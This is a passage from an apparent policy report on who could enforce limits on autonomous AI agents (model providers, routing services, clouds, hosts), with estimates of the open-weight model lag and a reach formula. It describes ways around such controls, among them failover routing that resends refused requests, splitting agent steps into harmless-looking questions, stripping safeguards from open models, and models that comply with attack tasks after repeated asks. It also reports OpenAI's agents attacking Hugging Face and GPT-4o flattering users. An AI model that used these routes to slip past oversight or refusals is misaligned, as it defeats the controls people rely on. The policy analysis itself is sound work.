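The 2025 AI Agent Index is closer to the subject because it covers products that take actions as well as answer questions. Most of its 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Staufer and colleagues write "nearly all" in their introduction but "the majority" in their detailed findings. The second wording is safer, since five of the 30 agents come from companies incorporated in China.

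The researchers began with 95 candidates, which they found by having language models search for agents. They checked the list against other collections and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. An agent had to meet four conditions about its abilities:

- It could work with limited supervision.
- It could pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls in a row.
- It could change things on a computer.
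- It could adapt to new tasks.

It also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills, and suitable for general work. Finally, it needed some sign of importance: substantial public interest (at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on one of several lists of major AI companies.

These conditions favour products from large companies, and the one about programming skills rules out homemade agents. They also exclude tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, although the index includes Claude Code because it can do other work. The index counts each product once, however many users it has, so it can't show what share of agents use the three model families.

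The list of 30 products gives a sense of how the number of companies grows further from the model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make ten of them, five Chinese companies make one each, and 14 other companies make the remaining 15. A rule for the makers of these agents would have to bind 22 companies, and this is a short list of prominent products. One website that the researchers used as a cross-check lists more than 600.

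Nine of the 30 products let customers choose between model providers. If only Anthropic capped consecutive tool calls, a customer of one of these products could switch to GPT and keep working. The three large providers would therefore have to apply the same limit at the same time, even if a regulator cared only about ordinary business customers.

### Spending and tokens

The best measure for a rule on model providers would be the share of agents' requests that each company answers. Only the providers have those records, and none can see its competitors' totals. Outsiders have to use spending or tokens instead, and the two measures can give very different results.

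Prices explain much of the difference. In June 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence found prices ranging from a few cents to several tens of dollars per million tokens. If one provider charged $30 per million tokens and another charged 10 cents, and customers spent 99% of their money on the first, the second would have 1% of the spending but about 75% of the tokens. A regulator who chose companies by their share of spending would leave out the second provider, even though it might be running most of the agents.

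When an investor in AI companies conducts a spending survey, it may also own part of a company that it is ranking, and it is likely to survey businesses with large software budgets. Such a survey can show where big companies spend, but it is unlikely to include a person who runs an agent and pays with a prepaid card.

Token counts reflect agents' work better, since agents use so many tokens, but companies publish them selectively. Google announced in May 2026 that it was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion (3.2 million billion) tokens a month, seven times as many as a year earlier. This would be enough for about 153 million runs of the 200-turn agent from the first section. But this is a company-wide total with no separate figure for agents, and we can't calculate a market share from it without comparable numbers from Google's competitors.

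A routing service gives a developer one account and one interface for many companies' models, and forwards each request to the model the developer has chosen. It can count tokens across competing providers, but only for its own customers, who are mostly people comparing models or looking for low prices. A bank with a direct contract with OpenAI, for example, isn't counted. The service's figures therefore tend to overstate the share of small and low-priced providers. Audience figures probably understate that share, because they leave out everyone who reaches a model through a program.

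### Why the largest clouds' share says little about agents

Hosting also looks concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest clouds, and by the usual industry estimates they receive more than half of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure. That spending covers small servers, but also databases, storage, large clusters of AI chips and the computing that model providers buy. The Autorité de la concurrence lists all three clouds among OpenAI's suppliers, so some of the clouds' revenue comes from running ChatGPT.

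An agent that calls a remote model adds very little to the spending that these market shares measure. If a small server costs $5 a month, a company that spends $1 million a month on AI chips counts for as much as 200,000 such servers, each of which could run several agents. The three clouds could therefore have most of the spending while most agents ran elsewhere, and the market shares would not show it.

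The number of alternative hosts matters more for enforcement. A company can rent out small virtual machines with little capital and no data centre of its own by dividing up a larger machine that it rents. A rule for the three largest clouds would cover many respectable business customers, but an operator who wanted to avoid it could move the scaffold to a small host.

A rule for hosts would therefore need to cover almost every company that rents out servers, including those in countries that haven't adopted the rule. Regulators could exempt the smallest hosts to spare them the expense of complying, but customers trying to evade the rule would move to those hosts. A rule that binds only a few companies makes more sense for clusters of AI chips, which far fewer companies can supply.

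### The same model from several sellers

Model providers also sell through other companies, so more than three companies sell the three developers' models. The large cloud providers run marketplaces where a customer can buy access to many companies' models with one account and one bill. The Autorité de la concurrence reports more than 100 models on Amazon's marketplace, Bedrock, and more than 200 on Google's. It also compared five marketplaces as of 1 June 2026, including those of two French companies, Scaleway and OVH. The table gives its results for closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights.

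| Closed model | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Scaleway | OVH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mistral Large (Mistral AI) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nova (Amazon) | Yes | No | No | No | No |

A rule covering every seller of GPT, Claude and Gemini in this comparison would have to bind five companies: the three developers, Amazon and Microsoft. Covering all six closed models would add xAI, Mistral AI and Scaleway, for a total of eight. The real number is somewhat higher because the comparison leaves out some marketplaces, such as Oracle's, but it is still small enough for a regulator to deal with each company individually.

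The number of companies grows quickly once open-weight models are included. Of the eight open-weight models or families in the same comparison, four were available on all five marketplaces, and any company with suitable hardware could also host such models.

A rule would also have to specify which company must act when a cloud provider resells a model. If it bound only "the developer", Amazon could serve GPT without applying the limit unless its contract with OpenAI required it. If it bound whoever runs the model, Anthropic would be responsible for customers who come to it directly, and cloud providers would be responsible for many of the others. Holding both the developer and the cloud provider responsible would cover resold models, but each might leave the checking to the other.

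The French regulator wants developers of models and agents to have fair access to customers, so it recommends that the European Commission consider bringing the marketplaces under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on very large platforms. This would give officials a list of the important marketplaces. But a duty to give every developer fair access could conflict with an autonomy rule that required a marketplace to remove a particular model or agent, so lawmakers would need to make the two laws compatible.

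### One request through four companies

A customer may never deal with a model provider or a marketplace. Perplexity builds its search agent on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and also sells its own API to developers. Users of a product built on that API may be three contracts away from the company whose model answers them. Amazon's shopping assistant, now called Alexa for Shopping, uses Claude as well as Amazon's models. The shopper has an account with Amazon, and Anthropic has no reason to know who the shopper is.

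Suppose a property company pays for an agent that contacts tenants about late rent. The agent's maker sends its requests to a routing service, which buys access to Claude from Amazon. One request then passes through four companies.

| Company | Customer it knows | What it can observe | Limit it could apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent maker | The property company, and probably the employee who logged in | The whole run, including real approvals | Require approval, or end the session |
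| Routing service | The agent maker | The text of each request | Refuse requests, or stop forwarding those that another company has refused |
| Amazon | The routing service | The text of each request it serves | Refuse requests, slow the account or suspend it |
| Anthropic | Amazon, and perhaps the routing service | Depends on the model and the contract | Train the model to stop and ask, set terms for resale, or withdraw the model |

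The agent's maker can best enforce a rule about human approval, because it wrote the scaffold and knows whether an employee clicked to approve an action. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze agents, which companies use for sales and marketing. Customers building an agent choose whether its actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run in the background without it. HubSpot could require approval for all Breeze agents.

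Amazon, by contrast, could stop the rent agent but couldn't single out the property company. Amazon's customer is the routing service, and suspending that account would cut off every developer who uses the service. To stop only the property company's use, Amazon would have to ask the routing service, which would ask the agent's maker. A regulator could shorten this process by requiring each seller to label every request with a code that stays the same for each of its customers. The code needn't reveal the customer's name to the next company, and Amazon could then refuse one customer's requests without affecting the others. But Amazon would have to trust the routing service to assign the codes honestly, and a customer who used two routing services would have two codes.

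Routing services could also let an agent exceed the limit without anyone deciding to evade the rule. Developers use these services partly to keep software running when one provider has a fault, so a service may automatically send a failed request to a different provider. If Amazon refuses the rent agent's fifty-first consecutive tool call and the routing service treats the refusal as a fault, it sends the same request to OpenAI, and the agent continues a few seconds later.

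A shared cap would still work after this move if each provider counted the tool calls in the transcript, because the whole transcript goes to OpenAI with the request. OpenAI would count the same 50 calls and also refuse. With a rate limit, though, an agent that spread its work over three providers would get three allowances, because each provider counts only the requests it receives. Regulators could also require routing services not to forward a request that a provider has refused on safety grounds, but providers would then have to label such refusals clearly.

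Regulating everyone in the chain directly would mean dealing with hundreds of agent makers, many of them small. Williams and colleagues, cited by Ansari, consider companies that adapt or build on somebody else's model an essential part of the chain, but argue that voluntary guidance and duties on upstream developers should come before direct regulation of these companies. For agents, the closest equivalent would be to regulate the eight or so sellers of closed models and require them to pass the limits on through their contracts. The sellers would have to check that their customers complied, but would have a commercial reason not to check too hard.

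### Providers in other jurisdictions

The United States could bind most of these companies on its own. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft are all American, and participants in the French regulator's consultation described Mistral AI as the only European alternative. On 12 June 2026, the American government used its export-control powers to order an end to non-Americans' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later.

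The order shows that a government can reach far through a single company, but also that a limit of this kind is hard to apply when access is sold through a chain of companies. To apply it precisely, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of people who used its models through a cloud, a routing service or another company's product. Without that information, a provider has to cut off more people than the order requires or accept that some people the order covers will keep access.

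Customers also respond to such orders. The Autorité de la concurrence treats the episode as a reason not to take access to the best models for granted, and quotes an EU commissioner as saying that it is never good to depend too much on one company or on foreign countries. If foreign customers switch to suppliers outside American control, a later rule would have to bind more companies to cover the same people.

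The main providers outside American and European control are Chinese. DeepSeek and the cloud company Alibaba both run agents on their own models, and the AI Agent Index includes products from Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. DeepSeek appears in the ranking by time but has no product among the index's 30 agents, so which Chinese companies count as important depends on the measure.

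The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the European market or deploy AI systems whose output people use in the EU, wherever those companies are based. It also covers importers, distributors and the representatives of foreign providers. The Act doesn't mention agents by name, though the French regulator thinks they could count as AI systems. An order against a Chinese provider with no European office would be hard to enforce, so officials might have to act against local distributors or have hosts block the provider's API. Customers can evade such a block with a relay.

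Amazon, Google and Microsoft, however, all sell access to open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba on their own marketplaces. An American rule could make the three American companies apply the same limits to an agent running on DeepSeek as to one running on Claude. It couldn't affect the agent if its owner sent the requests to DeepSeek's own API, because only the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to refuse them.

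Many Western businesses would hesitate to send confidential data to a server in China, which keeps some of them within reach of American and European rules. That concern would not deter someone using an agent to break into other people's systems. But the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 used Claude, even though Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers could presumably have used a Chinese model, so their choice suggests that Claude did the job better at the time.

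## What happens when users switch to open-weight models

A model provider can stop an agent only while the agent depends on that provider's model. If Anthropic or OpenAI cuts off an operator, the operator can run the same scaffold on an open-weight model. How much worse the agent performs depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones and how large a model the operator can run.

### How many months behind

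Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts the months between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to score at least as high. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, trailed by 3.4 months because it scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index of benchmark results, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, and Z.ai might need much longer than 3.4 months to reach that score.

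Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly (September) and six to seven months on cybersecurity (October). In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at around three months. The tests differ, so these figures are poor evidence that the gap has widened.

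The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. The seven-month estimate comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which a model has to work through a 32-step attack on its own. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released just under seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such simulations, but it is more relevant to a limit on autonomy, which targets long unsupervised runs.

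AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's general ability as comparable to that of GPT-5.2, then six months old, and its cyber ability as comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old. GLM-5.2 trails by 3.4 to nearly seven months, depending on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, trailed by five months on AISI's short tasks but by about eight on CAISI's overall measure, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

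The true gap between open and closed models may be at the longer end of the estimates. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. CAISI's software tests also showed a wider gap on an unpublished test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, compared with 81% to 90% for three leading closed models. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, compared with 61% to 80% for the same three models. Developers may have trained on the public problems, or the public test may have become too easy to separate the models.

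Private tests may also exaggerate the gap, because testers often use open models through third-party companies, which may run them badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running the downloaded weights itself and checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's own scores on two benchmarks. Overall, four to eight months seems a fair estimate of the gap.

### When last year's model is enough

A limit that only model providers enforce will hold back a determined operator until open-weight models can do the same job. If open models trail by L months, and closed models first became good enough for the job a months ago, the limit will work for roughly another

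max(0, L − a)

months. With a lag of six months, an ability that closed models gained this month stays exclusive to them for about six months, and one they gained in the spring may have only a few weeks left. If closed models could already do the job a year ago, the operator can switch today. A regulator that takes a year to write a rule would therefore be too late for the ability that prompted it, although the rule could still cover newer abilities.

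The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted were using Claude in September 2025. On AISI's simulated network, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released two months after it noticed the campaign. A similar group could probably now run such a campaign on a model that Anthropic can't switch off. The comparison is imperfect because the simulation has no active defenders and sets off no alarms.

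In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a later open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the strongest closed models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access.

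Whether an open-weight model is good enough depends on the operator's aim. Posting to social media or sorting invoices doesn't get much harder as models improve, so an operator who was satisfied with the closed models of 2025 can switch permanently to an open one. Breaking into a well-defended company does get harder, because the defenders can use newer closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders.

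Preparation helps only if security fixes reach users in time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users' browsers to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can study the fix doesn't need the best model if a weaker one can produce a working attack before users get the update.

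Open models have also been a realistic alternative for ordinary businesses for less time than the benchmarks suggest. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's revenue depends on. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, but if they are broadly right, few companies could have moved their agents to open models before the summer of 2026. Earlier records of switching would therefore understate how many companies would switch now.

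Operators can also narrow the gap by using more computation per task. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique for combining many attempts that brought a 4-billion-parameter model level with o3-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025. They also note that, unlike a closed model, a good scaffold spreads freely once someone has developed it. They expect some malicious users to choose open-weight models rather than try to trick a closed one into helping.

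### What a developer gives up at release

The developer of an open-weight model loses most of the controls that a model provider has. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, because it cannot delete other people's copies. It also cannot check the identities of the people who run those copies, monitor what they do or cut them off.

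A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse, or to stop and ask, but users who don't want this behavior can quickly remove it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Many users wouldn't need to retrain the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but when it worked as an agent on ten attack-development tasks of up to 300 turns each, it never refused to continue. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, but complied after AISI asked again a few times.

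Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once one person has modified a model, everyone else can use the modified copy. The framework, written jointly for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, deliberately leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system. They say there is no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse. But they also list monitoring, restricting access and withdrawing a model among the controls that release takes away, and a provider would use these against a runaway agent. Since developers can't observe how people use open models, the lack of evidence is weak support for the view that open release doesn't increase the risk. Z.ai also has an interest in that conclusion.

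A developer can keep control of a model for longer by delaying the release of its weights. In August 2026, Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked it the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. During such a delay, partners can report problems and the developer can still decide not to release the weights.

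### The hardware

The main obstacle to running a large model is memory, because the chips have to hold all of its parameters. The space needed is

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up about 1,050 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 525 GB at 4 bits. Using fewer bits saves space but rounds each parameter more coarsely, which somewhat lowers quality. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, as Z.ai seems to do, and found no significant loss of quality.

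The 8-bit version probably doesn't fit on eight Nvidia H200 chips, although their combined memory of 1,128 GB (141 GB each) appears to be enough. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a hardware calculator's page for a French open-weight model with 675 billion parameters, counts only 90% of each chip's memory as usable, which leaves 1,015 GB. The model also needs working memory for every token in the conversation, about 352 kilobytes for Mistral Large 3. At that rate, the 200-turn agent from the first section would need about 72 GB by its last turn, when its history reaches 204,000 tokens. The 4-bit version would leave about 490 GB free on the eight chips, enough for six such agents at full length if the larger model needs as much memory per token as Mistral Large 3.

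The table applies the formula to several models, using ApX's 90% allowance and ignoring working memory. The 1.05-trillion model is hypothetical.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 8 bits | H200 chips at 4 / 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 24 billion | 12 GB | 24 GB | 1 / 1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 119 billion | 60 GB | 119 GB | 1 / 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 338 GB | 675 GB | 3 / 6 |
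| Hypothetical model | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 1,050 GB | 5 / 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB | 12 / 23 |

Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports the size of Kimi K3. Moonshot later released the model's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anyone can therefore legally obtain the strongest of these models, but few people own the dozen or more chips it needs. Tse and colleagues likewise expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to lie mainly with well-resourced actors, because the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run.

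Renting a machine removes much of that obstacle. Vultr's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a page in a cloud company's documentation, provides a single command that downloads the model and runs it across eight chips. The command includes a setting for tool calls, so the model can run an agent immediately. Someone who can copy a command and pay for the machine needs little other expertise.

Most users don't need to rent a cluster, because they can buy access from an *inference host*, a company that runs open-weight models on its own hardware and charges by the token. One agent would leave a cluster idle most of the time, whereas an inference host can spread the cost over many customers. AISI estimated that an attack run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. At the same average prices, the 200-turn agent would cost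 about $18 on Opus, $10 on GLM-5.2 and 25 cents on DeepSeek. These estimates use the developers' own advertised prices, and other companies may charge more for the same models.

Hosts have more leverage over customers who need hardware to run a model than over those running small scaffolds, since a host knows who has ordered eight H200 chips and the customer can't quickly replace them. An inference host can do more, because it receives the transcript with each request, as a model provider does, and can refuse the next request. But a customer banned by an inference host only has to open an account with another company that sells the same model, whereas a customer banned by Anthropic loses Claude.

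### Small models on personal computers

A user who wants no company involved has to choose a model that fits on their own machine. According to community estimates published by Thunder Compute, a chip rental firm, Mistral's models with 3 to 14 billion parameters need 2 to 9 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, and its 24-billion-parameter model needs about 13 GB. A good consumer graphics card with 24 GB could hold any of these, or a model with 35 billion parameters, with room left for some working memory.

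Small open-weight models perform better than their size suggests. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter Alibaba model dated February 2026, scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Anthropic's August 2025 flagship, Claude Opus 4.1, at 144.7. Kimi K2.6, a much larger open model, scores 151.6, and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2. The Qwen estimate is uncertain, with a range of 141 to 151, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier finding that models on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

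The index averages many kinds of benchmark, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can stay on task through a long agent run. The large open models have at least been tested as agents, on PortBench and the simulated network described above. GLM-5.2, which CAISI had to run on data-centre chips, stalled at step 11 of AISI's attack on average. A model small enough for a home computer would probably stall sooner, but it may still be good enough to manage files, answer emails or post comments all night.

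### Are users switching?

There are good examples of people using open-weight models, but they don't show that anyone switched because of a limit. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Automated systems may download the same model repeatedly, and a single download can serve thousands of people, so downloads don't measure the number of users, let alone the number of agents.

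Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This shows that the model was good enough for urgent security work. But Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so its choice is a poor guide to what other companies would do.

Axios also mentions that researchers at the company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026. An "open-source agent" may be only a free scaffold that calls a closed model, and that model's provider could then have blocked its access. The report would need to identify the model to count as evidence of switching.

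Price alone would explain a lot of switching. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost per task of $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2 at the developers' advertised prices. The same comparison gave $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company with thousands of routine tasks has good reason to move them to the cheaper models, whether or not anyone limits its agents.

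Customers who switch to open-weight models for a lower price are already beyond the model providers' reach when a limit takes effect, though many would have complied with it. Those who switch to escape the limit are the people it was aimed at. Usage figures that combine the two groups could make a limit look useless when many customers were leaving anyway, or harmless when the few who left because of it were the most dangerous.

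A researcher could estimate how much of a drop in use a limit caused by comparing customers it affects with similar customers it doesn't. In a hypothetical example, 20% of customers with long-running agents cut their use by more than half in the month after a provider caps consecutive tool calls, compared with 8% of customers with short-running agents. If the two groups had behaved alike before the cap, it would account for about 12 of the 20 percentage points. Anthropic's limits on third-party agent programs could provide a real test, although users who left after those limits may have been avoiding a higher bill. Only the provider has the data for such a comparison, and it can't see where the customers went.

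A routing service could help track users who switch to open-weight models, because it can record a customer moving from Claude to GLM on the same day, although its customers are not typical. Internet scans could also count the model servers that careless owners have left open.

### Agents that use both kinds of model

An operator can combine open and closed models in one agent. The scaffold can give most steps to a cheap open model and call a closed one only when the open model gets stuck. The closed model's provider then sees only a small part of the run, and how much it learns depends on what the scaffold sends.

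Suppose the 200-turn agent uses a closed model for every twentieth turn and an open model for the other 190. If it forwards the full history each time, the closed provider receives 1.14 million tokens, about 5% of the 20.9 million in the original example. The provider still sees the whole run, because the last request contains the full transcript. It could also still enforce a cap on consecutive tool calls by counting the open model's calls in that history. At AISI's average prices for Opus and DeepSeek, the run would cost about $1.20, compared with $18 for Opus alone. The real cost would probably be higher, because scattered requests benefit less from prompt caching.

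The scaffold could also turn each hard step into a separate question. Ten questions of 5,000 tokens each would total 50,000 tokens, or 0.2% of the original. None needs a tool list or mentions an agent, so to the provider they look like requests for help with a piece of code. A cap on tool calls wouldn't apply, nor would a rule that only verified accounts may use tools. The operator might not be trying to evade these limits, since many developers would design an agent this way to save money.

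How much it helps to ask a closed model questions depends on why the open model gets stuck. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled on the simulated network because they lacked the skill for a particular step or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. If GLM-5.2 only lacked a skill at step 11, a well-written question to a closed model might let it continue. If it had lost track of the plan, the closed model would have to take over the run, and that model's provider would see the agent's activity again.

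When an agent uses a closed model only for the hard steps and an open-weight model for the rest, the closed provider still sees the steps that are often the most revealing. A request for an attack on a specific flaw reveals more than 190 requests to list files. A provider that reserves strong cyber capabilities for vetted customers can refuse that request without knowing that it came from an agent. Limits on what a model will help with therefore remain more effective under this kind of mixing than limits on how long an agent runs.

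### A rough estimate of reach

A simple formula can combine the effects of coverage, detection and switching:

reach = s × d × (1 − m)

Here s is the share of the targeted activity that passes through companies bound by the rule, d is the share of that activity those companies detect, and m is the share of detected operators who continue elsewhere. Reach is the share of the targeted activity that the rule stops. Customers who leave over price lower s, and those who leave to escape the limit raise m.

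All the values in this table are invented. They are meant to show how the result changes as activity moves to open-weight models.

| Where most of the activity is | Companies bound | s | d | m | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | Model providers | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| Closed models | Hosts | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Open-weight models | Model providers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
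| Open-weight models | Hosts of AI chips | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.126 |

While most agents depend on closed models, model providers stop more than four times as much agent activity as hosts do. To match them, hosts would have to detect 93% of the activity on their machines, which is unrealistic for small scaffolds. When most agents use open-weight models, fewer requests reach the model providers, and more of the people they cut off have an alternative. Hosts of AI chips then do better, because they can see large customers more easily and a cluster is harder to replace than a small server.

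The second result is much less certain. If the chip hosts detected only one in seven cases instead of three in ten, their reach would fall to that of the model providers. Three in ten may well be too high, because it is hard for a host to tell an agent from a chatbot.

How large m is depends heavily on the operator. An honest company whose agent has run out of control does not want it to continue elsewhere, so m might be 0.1. With the other values from the first row, reach would be 0.36. For an operator who wants an unsupervised agent and knows how to set up an open model, m might be 0.9 and reach 0.04. A single average would hide that the rule prevents many accidents but hardly any deliberate misuse.

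The enforcers also affect each other's reach. Many people who switch from a model provider to an open-weight model rent chips or buy from an inference host. If also binding the companies they rent or buy from lowered m for the model providers from 0.6 to 0.4 in the third row, the model providers' reach would rise from 0.06 to 0.09.

The formula treats everyone who switches as having escaped completely, even though a weaker model can do less. If switchers keep a share r of their former ability, the last factor becomes 1 − m × r. With r at 0.5, the model providers' reach would rise from 0.28 to 0.34 while closed models dominate and from 0.06 to about 0.105 when open models do. Chip hosts' reach would stay at 0.126, because an operator who moves to another cluster keeps the same model. The advantage of chip hosts in the last row would nearly disappear. But r would grow as the lag between open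 and closed models shrank, and it is already close to 1 for a task that needs only last year's ability.

The formula counts only operators whom a company detects, so it omits those who would never start an unsupervised agent if they expected to lose their account. This deterrence may matter more than detection for businesses with a reputation to protect. The formula also weights all operators equally, although the few who could do the most damage are probably the best at avoiding detection and the quickest to switch.

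It also leaves out when an agent is detected and whether a rule interrupts honest customers. Detecting an agent after it has emptied a database still adds to d. Finally, a rule can make the remaining activity harder to see. When an operator moves from Claude to an open model on a rented cluster, Anthropic no longer receives the transcript, and the new host doesn't normally read it.

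## Who would set the limits, and the objections to each choice

Model providers can currently stop more agents than hosts can, but they also earn more from agents and run agents of their own. Hosts have less to gain from an agent's work, but to find agents they would have to examine machines they have promised customers not to look into. A government could write the rule and leave enforcement to companies. That would answer some of these objections, but it would raise constitutional questions in the United States, and the government may want agents without limits.

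### Providers that also sell agents

At AISI's average price for Claude Opus, the 200-turn agent from the first section costs its owner about $18. If the provider stopped it after 50 tool calls and the owner never came back, the agent would have sent about 1.5 million tokens, and the provider would earn a little over $1, losing more than 90% of the revenue. The provider would lose nothing if the owner returned and continued the run. A provider that chose its own cap would therefore have a reason to set it high, and little reason to check whether a person or a script wrote "continue".

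Providers also have a reason to be too strict with customers that compete with them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, and also sell model access to companies with competing tools. In August 2026, OpenAI said it intended to cut off one of those companies, Cursor, after SpaceX bought it. SpaceX has an AI business that competes with OpenAI. OpenAI didn't need a safety rule to do this, but a safety rule would give a provider a more respectable reason for a similar decision.

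Even a rule that treated everyone alike could favour the provider's own product. Anthropic, for example, can see human approvals only in its own scaffold, Claude Code. If a rule allowed long runs only with proof of approval, rival scaffolds that call Claude could not supply it, and customers who wanted long runs would have a reason to switch to Claude Code.

Banks also profit from the customers they have to report to the authorities, so governments write the rules and fine banks that ignore them. A regulator could likewise set the cap, apply it to the provider's own agents, and let customers appeal refusals. It could also define a proof of approval that any scaffold can produce. These measures would deal with most of the unfairness to rivals.

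Making providers police themselves is harder. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's reports would have learned of the attack on Hugging Face even later than OpenAI did. Outside inspectors with access to the provider's internal runs would help, but they would need to see some of the company's most valuable secrets.

### Hosts that promised not to look

A small server firm earns the same few dollars a month whether a machine runs an agent or a website, so it has no financial stake in whether agents are limited. The largest hosts also sell models, and any of them could use an autonomy rule to hinder agents that call a competitor's model.

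The stronger objection to having hosts set the limits is surveillance. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, compares what the three largest cloud providers tell customers about access to their data. Amazon says it doesn't access customer content without consent, except to comply with the law. Microsoft says it denies its staff access by default, builds no backdoors, and answers government requests only through valid legal process. Google is less explicit and reserves the right to process customer data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. All three also sell confidential computing.

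A host that inspected machines under a statute might not breach its contracts, because of the exceptions for legal orders, but it would still give customers much less privacy than they thought they were buying. For customers who use confidential computing, the host would first have to build a way into their machines, which would weaken protection for hospitals and banks as well as for anyone hiding an agent.

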